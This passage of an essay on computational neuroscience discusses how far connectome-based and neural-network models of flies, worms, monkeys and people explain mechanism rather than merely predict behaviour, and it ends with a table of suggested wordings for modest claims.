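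Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. They took the connections from a connectome and trained the model's remaining properties by having it detect motion in simple films. They did not fit the model to recordings of neurons. Training produced 50 versions, whose activity agreed almost entirely with the findings of 26 studies of living flies. The versions correctly identified T4 and T5, the cells known to detect motion.

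That is a strong result for a model that was not trained on the recordings, but it concerns what neurons respond to, not what happens when someone silences them. Some of the model's neurons outside T4 and T5 also seem to detect motion. Jakob Macke, a co-author, called it "an empirical question" whether the same neurons do so in flies.

Recordings from many more types of cell have since tested such predictions. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford found that models based on connectomes often, but not always, predict correctly whether a neuron prefers light or dark spots. Many of the models also assume that a physically large neuron responds to a proportionally large part of the visual field, which was not true in the flies. Cell types that shared an input did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares the models to a pointillist painting, where the picture is clear from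 a distance but no single dot can be relied on. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, similarly concludes that models with simple neurons, like Shiu's, make sound predictions for populations of neurons but not for single cells, because they have to assume the strength of each synapse and ignore much of what goes on inside a neuron.

### Wiring and signalling in a worm

The most direct test of a wiring diagram is to stimulate every neuron in turn and record which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, nearly did this in the head of the worm whose connectome drives the digital sphinx. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds with a narrowly focused beam while recording the rest. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Stimulating one neuron reliably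 changed the activity of the other in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the researchers simulated the whole network rather than compare these responses directly with synapse counts. The simulation used the synapse counts, connection signs estimated from the genes each neuron expresses, and common assumptions about timing. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger responses in the worm. But the predicted sizes were so far off that $R^2$ was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some pairs with almost no predicted response showed a large one.

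Fitting the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor, partly because neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. In worms with a mutation that disrupts this release, predictions from the connectome were somewhat better, though still poor. It is also hard to guess whether a connection excites or inhibits. The neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a small protein with the opposite effect.

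The same laboratory later found that the wiring matters more than this comparison suggests. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a model that the researchers trained on part of the stimulation data and tested on the rest. When they allowed it to use only connections in the connectome, it predicted the remaining responses well, even between neurons with no direct connection, by using indirect routes. It did poorly when they scrambled the wiring or removed the restriction. A claim about wiring needs this kind of control. The results suggest that most signals do travel along the wires, although we can't predict their effects from the connectome alone.

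The worm and fly results can be reconciled because the two studies asked different questions. Pugliese and colleagues asked whether stimulating a neuron would make any of the leg motor neurons rhythmic, and the answer hardly changed across random draws of the cells' unknown properties. Randi and colleagues asked how large the response was between every pair of neurons, which depends heavily on those properties. A modeller with a connectome but no recordings can reasonably hope to answer the first kind of question, but finding the sizes of individual responses will probably require stimulating the neurons and measuring.

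### Where interventions mislead

Silencing a part may change nothing because another part takes over. In the full simulation of the nerve cord, silencing I1 did not stop the rhythm because other inhibitory neurons compensated. A biologist running that experiment on a fly could wrongly conclude that I1 has no part in walking. Silencing neurons in pairs would help, but 20 candidates make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If an animal has lacked a neuron since it was an embryo, its nervous system may also have developed differently to make up for the loss, so researchers often prefer to silence the neuron suddenly in a normal adult.

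The opposite mistake is to credit a neuron with an effect that the method caused. The light warms the tissue and can spread to neighbouring cells, and a genetic line may label more neurons than intended. Researchers check for such effects by shining the same light on animals without the light-sensitive protein. Other side effects are harder to remove. The worms in Randi and colleagues' study were held still, and even when free, worms of that strain are much less active than ordinary ones, so their neurons may signal differently from those of a crawling worm.

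The result of an intervention can also fit several mechanisms equally well. In Pugliese and colleagues' model, no neuron can produce a rhythm alone, so the rhythm has to come from the connections. In some other animals, including mammals, certain neurons in the breathing circuit fire in rhythmic bursts even when cut off from the rest of it. If E1 were a neuron like this, stimulating DNg100 would still make a fly walk, brighter light might well make it step faster, and silencing E1 would still stop the walking. None of these experiments could therefore distinguish the two mechanisms. Recording from E1 while blocking its input from I1 and E2 could distinguish them, provided that DNg100 stayed active. E1 would keep bursting if it produces the rhythm itself, but would settle to a steady firing rate if it depends on the loop.

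Finally, an intervention tests a model only if the modeller has not already used its result to fit the model. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley and his colleagues silenced sets of visual neurons in male flies, recorded how the flies' courtship changed, and trained a network on the results. This method, which they call *knockout training*, gives the network information that recordings from undisturbed flies don't contain. But when such a network reproduces the effect of silencing those neurons, it has only fitted its training data. Evidence that it captures the mechanism has to come from elsewhere. In this case, the connectome later confirmed some of the network's predictions about wiring.

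A modeller who trains on interventions should hold some out for testing, preferably whole kinds of intervention rather than a random tenth of the trials. Combinations are a good choice, because models that fit the single interventions perfectly can still predict different results for a pair. Suppose silencing neuron P slows a fly by 3 millimetres a second, and silencing neuron Q does the same. Silencing both should slow the fly by 6 if P and Q contribute separately, by 3 if P acts only through Q, and by more than 6 if each can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

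## What a fitted model is good for when its mechanism is unknown

Psychologists can't silence chosen neurons in human volunteers, and biologists lack the genetic tools to do so in most animals. As a result, the mechanism often stays unknown even when a model fits well. Defenders of flexible models argue that such a model can still be worth having. In several cases they are right, provided that no one claims more for the model than the evidence supports.

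### When prediction is the goal

Sometimes people need only a model's predictions. Breiman (2001) gives an example from his consulting work in *Statistical Modeling*. In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which compounds contained chlorine. A trained chemist could tell from a compound's mass spectrum, the pattern of fragments it breaks into, but this took a long time. Breiman used 25,000 compounds to build a decision tree, which classifies compounds using a series of yes-or-no questions about the spectrum, and tested it on 5,000 others. It was right 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. A theory of how molecules break apart would not have made these predictions more useful to the agency.

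Breiman thought that statisticians undervalued this kind of work. By his estimate, 98 per cent of them assumed an equation for how nature turns inputs into outputs, fitted its parameters and drew their conclusions from the fitted equation. Such conclusions, he wrote, "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Different equations could fit the same data and pass all the usual checks, yet imply different things about how nature works. He preferred to treat nature's workings as unknown and judge a model by its accuracy on new cases. By this standard, he called an earlier attempt to forecast Los Angeles smog from more than 450 weather variables a failure, because it gave too many false alarms in the two years of data held back for testing.

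He also treated predictive accuracy as a measure of how well a model emulates nature, but it measures only how well the model's outputs match nature's. The two-unit systems described earlier produce identical outputs with different wiring.

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) made a similar case to psychologists, arguing that the field's theories of mechanism had little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. In one of their examples, a researcher measures 50 people and tries to account for an outcome using 20 traits that are unrelated to one another and only weakly correlated (0.1) with the outcome. On average, the fitted equation appears to explain 45 per cent of the variation among those 50 people, but it explains only 2 per cent when applied to new people.

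The model closest to the true mechanism may not predict best. Suppose a drug raises a test score by 1 point, but a small trial estimates that effect with a typical error of 3 points. A model that ignores the drug is wrong by 1 point for everyone who takes it, which adds 1 to its average squared error for those people. A model that includes the drug has the right structure, but the error in its estimate adds 9. Leaving the drug out therefore gives better forecasts, but it doesn't show that the drug does nothing. Del Giudice's *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* warns against drawing such conclusions, because they explain the world with a model that was deliberately simplified to predict it.

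Yarkoni and Westfall expect a period of concentrating on prediction to improve explanation in the long run, but success at prediction has not yet confirmed this. Centaur predicts choices in many experiments, but nobody has extracted from it the unified theory its makers hope for.

Under the stricter standard of the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, a model explains a behaviour only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Breiman's tree explains nothing by this standard, because its questions do not correspond to steps in the break-up of a molecule. The trained decoder of the digital sphinx also fails. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations meet the standard for the changes in permeability but not for the channels that produce them, which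 is roughly what Hodgkin and Huxley themselves claimed.

A model can fail this standard and still help someone find a mechanism. *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, by Crook and Kästner, defends complex networks against the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who sees a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. Her example is decoding arm movements from the motor cortex, where an old, simple method is easy to follow but inaccurate, and a recurrent network is accurate but opaque. Crook and Kästner answer that a model that is hard to understand may, after enough work, teach us more about the brain than an easy one. They are right that understanding a model is different from understanding the brain, but this also counts against the networks, since someone could trace every weight in the sphinx and learn almost nothing about flies.

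Kaplan and Craver's standard is the right one for judging whether a model explains something, but it gives the agency no reason to discard its tree. It would count against a model built for prediction if the model failed on the kinds of cases it will be used for, or if a simpler model predicted just as well.

### How much a simple theory misses

A flexible network can also serve as a benchmark for a theory. If the network predicts people's choices much better than the theory does from the same information, the theory is missing something.

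Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, tried this on the horizon task, the slot-machine game described earlier that ends with either one free choice or six. With six choices left, people become less consistent on the first of them. Psychologists call this *random exploration*, and the standard model accounts for it with a noise parameter, $\eta$. The probability of choosing machine $a$ is

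$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta R + \alpha\,\Delta I + B)/\eta}}$$

where $\Delta R$ is the difference between the machines' average payouts so far and $\Delta I$ records which machine the player knows less about. The free parameters are $\eta$, the bonus $\alpha$ for choosing the less familiar machine, and a preference $B$ for one side. A larger $\eta$ brings every choice closer to a coin toss. But $\eta$ absorbs whatever the rest of the equation misses, so some of the "noise" could be a pattern nobody has thought of.

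Luo and colleagues pooled 169,376 games by 1,392 people and trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. They scored each model on held-out games by its *pseudo-R²*,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{null}}}$$

where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood and the null model knows only how often people choose each side. A pseudo-R² of 0 means no improvement on the null model, and 1 means perfect prediction. The last column below converts the scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

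| Model | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 50% |
| Standard model | 0.217 | 58% |
| Weakest network, with two hidden units | 0.312 | 62% |
| Best network | 0.385 | 65% |

So the standard model, as fitted, misses a good deal of predictable behaviour. The gap doesn't identify the missing pattern, and Luo and colleagues did not look inside their networks to find it. The gap also doesn't show that the standard theory is wrong, because part of it may come from the fitting. The networks were given each player's identity and trained on everyone's games together, while the standard model's parameters for each person were apparently estimated from that person's games alone, about fifty of each length. Estimates from so few games are unreliable, and this score heavily penalises confident predictions that are wrong.

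The accuracy figures, which count how often a model's favoured option was the one chosen, support this suspicion:

| Model | One free choice | Six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one fit for everybody | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, not told who is playing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Standard, fitted person by person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks, told who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Without information about the player, the networks were hardly more accurate than a three-parameter equation. Most of their advantage therefore seems to come from capturing how people differ rather than how a typical person decides. A fairer comparison would use a version of the standard model that estimates everyone's parameters together, so that each person's estimates also draw on other people's data. If that version matched the networks' accuracy, the theory would be missing much less than the gap between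 0.217 and 0.385 suggests.

The paper's title comes from the other comparison in the table. Flexible networks predicted long games less accurately than short ones. If the extra variability in long games were a hidden pattern, the networks should have learned it and predicted both almost equally well. The gap remained when the researchers used only each person's first game, and when they let the networks carry information over from earlier games. The last result is weaker than it looks, because those networks may have failed to use the extra information. They were right 78.4 per cent of the time on short games and 73.0 per cent on long ones, no better than networks without it.

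A network can only set a minimum on how predictable people are. A player might choose the left machine whenever the second hand of the clock is in the left half of the dial. Every choice would then have a definite cause, but no network given only choices and payouts would find it. Luo and colleagues make the same point about gaze, fidgeting and boredom, which nobody recorded. They are therefore more careful in their discussion than in their title. They conclude that the limits of the standard model cannot fully account for the extra variability, which is consistent with real randomness but does not establish it. If eye-tracking data made long games as predictable as short ones, that would overturn even the weaker reading.

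### Networks small enough to read

To find out what a theory misses, a researcher needs a network whose workings are readable. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks of one to four units to the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice in tasks where the better option changes without warning. These networks predicted the animals' choices better than any of the more than 30 established models the researchers tried, and about as well as much larger networks. Networks fitted to people's choices typically needed 5 to 20 units.

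With one unit, everything the network retains from the past comes down to a single number, its current preference:

$$L = \ln\frac{p(\text{option 1})}{p(\text{option 2})}$$

Ji-An and colleagues plotted how much $L$ changes after each kind of event, such as an unrewarded choice of option 1, for every starting value of $L$. The established theories predict different curves. If an animal learns the value of each option from its rewards, an unrewarded choice moves it towards indifference. If it is working out which option is currently better, it treats a failure of option 1 as a success for option 2, so its preference moves past indifference to option 2. The network fitted to one monkey mostly followed the first pattern, but its curves bent where that theory predicts straight lines, which suggests that the monkey's learning rate depended on its existing preference.

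A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices suggested that, after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. For example, if an option is worth 0.2, the alternative is worth 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.2, an unrewarded choice of the first option lowers its value to 0.16 in the usual model but raises it to 0.28 with the drift. If the choice parameter $\beta$ is 5, the probability of choosing the weaker option again falls from 12 to 10 per cent in the usual model but rises from 12 to 17 per cent with the drift.

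The researchers checked such findings in two ways. They fitted their networks to simulated animals that followed known rules, and the networks predicted as well as the true rules did. They also added the drift to an ordinary learning model, which predicted better than versions with the usual drift to zero and almost as well as the two-unit network. This result shows that the pattern is in the data and that a simple equation can express it.

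But Ji-An and colleagues used only data from earlier studies. The example above suggests a new experiment. An experimenter could make an animal choose its less favoured option, withhold the reward and see whether the animal becomes more willing to choose that option again. A habit of repeating the last choice would have the same effect, so the experimenter should also vary the value of the alternative. The drift predicts that willingness will rise more when the alternative is better, while a fixed habit would raise it by the same amount every time. If the rise didn't depend on the alternative, the proposed rule would be wrong.

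A network needed 500 to 3,000 trials from an animal before it beat the established models. With fewer trials, the researchers first trained a large network on all the subjects and then trained a small one to copy its predictions for each individual. The number of units in a network estimates how many summaries of the past a predictor needs, not how many parts the brain has, since a brain could compute two summaries with a million neurons.

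Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, used larger networks and, unusually, fitted them to people's mistakes. In their task, a person sees two coloured items, waits, learns from a cue which item matters and reports its colour. People sometimes report the other item's colour, a *swap error*, and they do so more often when the two items were close together. A network trained to be accurate never learns to do this, so the researchers trained networks to reproduce the whole spread of answers, errors included. Real experiments yield too few answers for this, so they generated artificial ones from a hand-tuned statistical model of swap errors.

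They then compared the networks with existing recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. In the monkeys, the patterns of activity for the colours of the two items lie in two planes, which are roughly perpendicular before the cue and become parallel once it appears. Networks trained to make swap errors at about the monkeys' rate showed the same change. Networks trained only for accuracy, or on artificial answers without swap errors, did not show the full effect. The training used no neural recordings, so the networks fitted to behaviour successfully predicted a pattern in neural activity.

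It is still a match to something the researchers already knew about, and the most interesting network is the hardest to check. That network makes more swap errors when the items are close together, but the monkeys always saw the items in the same two places, so their data can't test this. The network also makes a new prediction, that swap errors will be more common on trials when the two planes are closer to parallel before the cue. Radmard and colleagues write that such predictions "await experimental verification". If swap errors were equally common whatever the angle between the planes, the network would be wrong about how they arise.

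### Doing without a part

Some claims in biology are about what a behaviour requires, for example that an animal must have a map in its head to find its way back to food. One system that produces the behaviour without the supposed requirement is enough to refute such a claim, even if the system resembles no animal.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for a result of this kind about planning. Their agent lives in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares and sees only a small area around itself. It has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. A recurrent network of 512 units controls it. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its actions.

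In a new world, the trained agent first made looping trips out from its starting point, much as some insects do, and later went straight back to places where it had found food. It preferred patches that it had visited recently, that had held more cows and where it had met fewer predators. An agent without recurrent connections did much worse, so the task needs memory. To look for planning, the researchers used the network's current activity to predict the agent's future position. Their predictions were better than chance 50 to 100 steps ahead, and they describe the agent's behaviour as planning-like.

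Besides earning rewards, however, the network had to report its position relative to where it started, and training penalised it for errors. When the researchers removed this objective, they could no longer predict the agent's position better than chance, and the agent did worse in large worlds. The evidence for planning therefore comes only from agents trained to track their position, so it would be misleading to say that planning emerged from reward alone.

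Predicting where an agent will be doesn't show that it plans. Anyone who knows a thrown ball's position and velocity can predict where it will be in half a second, though the ball doesn't plan. An agent that tends to keep walking in the same direction would be predictable in the same way. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) concede that behaviour alone hardly separates planning from deciding moment by moment or following a simple rule, but they still regard the predictions from the network's activity as a strong indicator of planning. A better test would be to find moments when the agent is in the same place and facing the same way but about to visit different patches, and check whether the network's activity already differs. An even better one would be to change that activity and see whether the agent goes to the other patch.

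Training may have created a world model in the network's recurrent connections, even though none was built in. The result therefore supports a claim about design, that an agent can explore, remember and return to food without a built-in planning component. If the behaviour disappeared without the position objective, that would count against the claim, because the agent would have needed a part that its designers had in effect supplied. The authors suggest looking for the same signs of planning in insects. Until someone does, the study only makes it more plausible that a small nervous system could work this way.

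*On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience* (Duarte, Al-Hejji and colleagues, 2026) defends such models against reviewers who call them too simple to reveal anything about a brain. It argues that every model is a kind of metaphor, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a metaphor is correct. That argument doesn't apply to the hypotheses people draw from a model, which are either true or false of animals.

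A model whose mechanism is unknown can still suggest a hypothesis to test in the brain. In classical theories of learning, an animal stores a single number for the reward it expects, and dopamine neurons signal the difference between that number and the reward it receives. Engineers had found that artificial agents do better if they learn a range of possible rewards. A guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same average, but an agent that tracks the range can tell them apart. Dabney and colleagues searched for such a code in the brains of mice and found one. If the neurons' responses had all reflected the same average, the hypothesis would have failed.

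The article's other examples are less persuasive because most reproduce findings biologists already had. One is the 2018 network with grid-like units, which is doubtful evidence for the reasons given earlier. Duarte and colleagues also damaged artificial agents to imitate depression and schizophrenia, and saw behaviour like that of patients. Many kinds of damage might produce that behaviour, so the resemblance is a reason to test the proposed cause in animals or people, but not yet to believe it.

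### Whether the task settles the algorithm

A more ambitious defence is that if a task can be done well in only a few ways, a network trained on it may well find the brain's way, without anyone having to match the brain in detail. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue for a version of this. They think the task, the general design of the network and a very few biological facts greatly narrow down the possible algorithms. The facts they stress are that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that activity uses energy.

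These two facts can help choose between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, $a$ and $b$, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. One neuron could carry $a$ and the other $b$, or they could carry the mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Both schemes hold the same information. If firing rates could be negative, both would also use the same energy, measured as the average squared activity summed over the two neurons (0.67). But firing rates can't be negative, so each neuron needs a constant added to its activity. The constant is 1 for the unmixed neurons and 1.41 for the mixed ones, because their range is wider. This raises the energy to 2.67 for the unmixed scheme and 4.67 for the mixed one. A network that saves energy will therefore give each quantity its own neuron.

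This is an attractive answer to the problem of relabelled hidden units, where any reversible mixture gave the same output, but it depends on the inputs. If $a$ and $b$ were never both large at once, the mixtures could have the narrower range and use fewer resources.

Whittington and Dorrell also describe a case in which the algorithm changes. A network must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and a third input signals the correct answer, either strongly or faintly. The network learns to read a strong signal with two hidden neurons, but when the signal is faint it uses four, one for each combination of the other two inputs. They calculate that minimising energy use alone would favour this switch. Recording the hidden neurons would show which method the network was using.

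They think that ion channels, spikes, dendrites and much else matter less for the choice of algorithm, though they allow exceptions and admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". It is strongest for navigation and planning, where researchers can state the task precisely, and weakest for vision, where they often can't. It would count against the thesis if networks with the same task, design and energy limits regularly learned different algorithms when they started from different random weights, or if adding a supposedly unimportant detail, such as spikes, often changed the algorithm to the one the brain uses.

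There is already good evidence that training a network on a task does not by itself make it match neural activity or human behaviour. Radmard and colleagues' networks were accurate but did not reproduce the activity of the monkeys' neurons. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* reports that networks trained on a task without further limits found the best strategy, which people don't use. The network that behaved most like people had every limit the researchers had identified, such as a restricted working memory. But they had inferred those limits from people's behaviour on the task, so some resemblance was expected. Measuring the limits in a separate experiment would make the match more convincing.

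Other researchers do not judge the whole approach by any one model. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between a research programme's core, which its members do not test directly, and a surrounding belt of hypotheses, which they test and replace. For example, when a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they doubted Newton. The core of the neuroconnectionist programme is the claim that artificial neural networks, defined by their design, training data, objective and learning rule, are the best way to understand how brains compute. By Lakatos's standard, the programme is *progressive* if it keeps producing new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if it only keeps confirming much the same ideas.

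Doerig and colleagues judge the use of neural networks as models of the brain to be highly progressive. It has led to successful predictions about neurons. Researchers have used networks to design images that activate chosen neurons in the visual system more strongly than natural pictures do. Bao and colleagues used the late layers of an image-recognition network to identify a small set of dimensions on which objects vary, then found that neurons in a monkey's visual cortex responded according to those dimensions, including in regions where nobody had known what the cells responded to. However, Doerig and colleagues also report that networks that are better at recognising images used to be better at predicting brain activity too, but that this is no longer true among newer designs.

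When a network fails, for instance because tiny changes to a picture fool it but not a person, Doerig and colleagues treat the failure as a "signpost" towards a better network. That is reasonable once or twice, but if every failure is treated this way, no result can count against the programme. To the objection that networks don't handle symbols as people do, they reply that a neural network can in principle implement any symbol-handling system. But if a framework can express every theory, the success of one of those theories doesn't support the framework.

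Their own standard still gives a usable test, because it applies over a period of years. The programme would be in trouble if, over the next decade, its networks' advance predictions mostly failed and the networks matched each new experimental result only after someone had altered them. It would be in worse trouble if a rival approach predicted the same results in advance. Even if the programme flourished, that would not be evidence that any particular network in it works like a brain.

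### How to word the weaker claims

Authors who have one of these weaker results can state it fully without suggesting a mechanism. The examples below use the studies described above.

| What the model is for | Wording |
|---|---|
| Prediction | "The tree classified 95 per cent of 5,000 new compounds correctly. We do not suggest that its questions correspond to steps in how molecules break apart, and it may do worse on compounds unlike these." |
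| Measuring what a theory misses | "A network predicted held-out choices better than the standard model as we fitted it. Some of what that model treats as noise is therefore predictable. We have not identified the pattern, and choices that no model predicted may still have causes." |
| Suggesting a hypothesis | "The fitted network suggests that an unrewarded option drifts in value towards its alternative. Adding this rule improved predictions of existing data. Nobody has yet tested it in a new experiment." |
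| Showing that a part is unnecessary | "An agent with no built-in world model learned to explore and return to food. We also trained it to track its position. We have not shown that it plans, or that any animal works this way." |
| Narrowing the possible algorithms | "Networks that had to keep their activity positive and economical developed responses like those of the recorded neurons. This makes the algorithm they use a better candidate. Other constraints might produce the same responses." |
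| Defending a line of research | "Networks of this kind have made several predictions that experiments later confirmed, which is a reason to keep developing them. It is not evidence that the present network has the right mechanism." |
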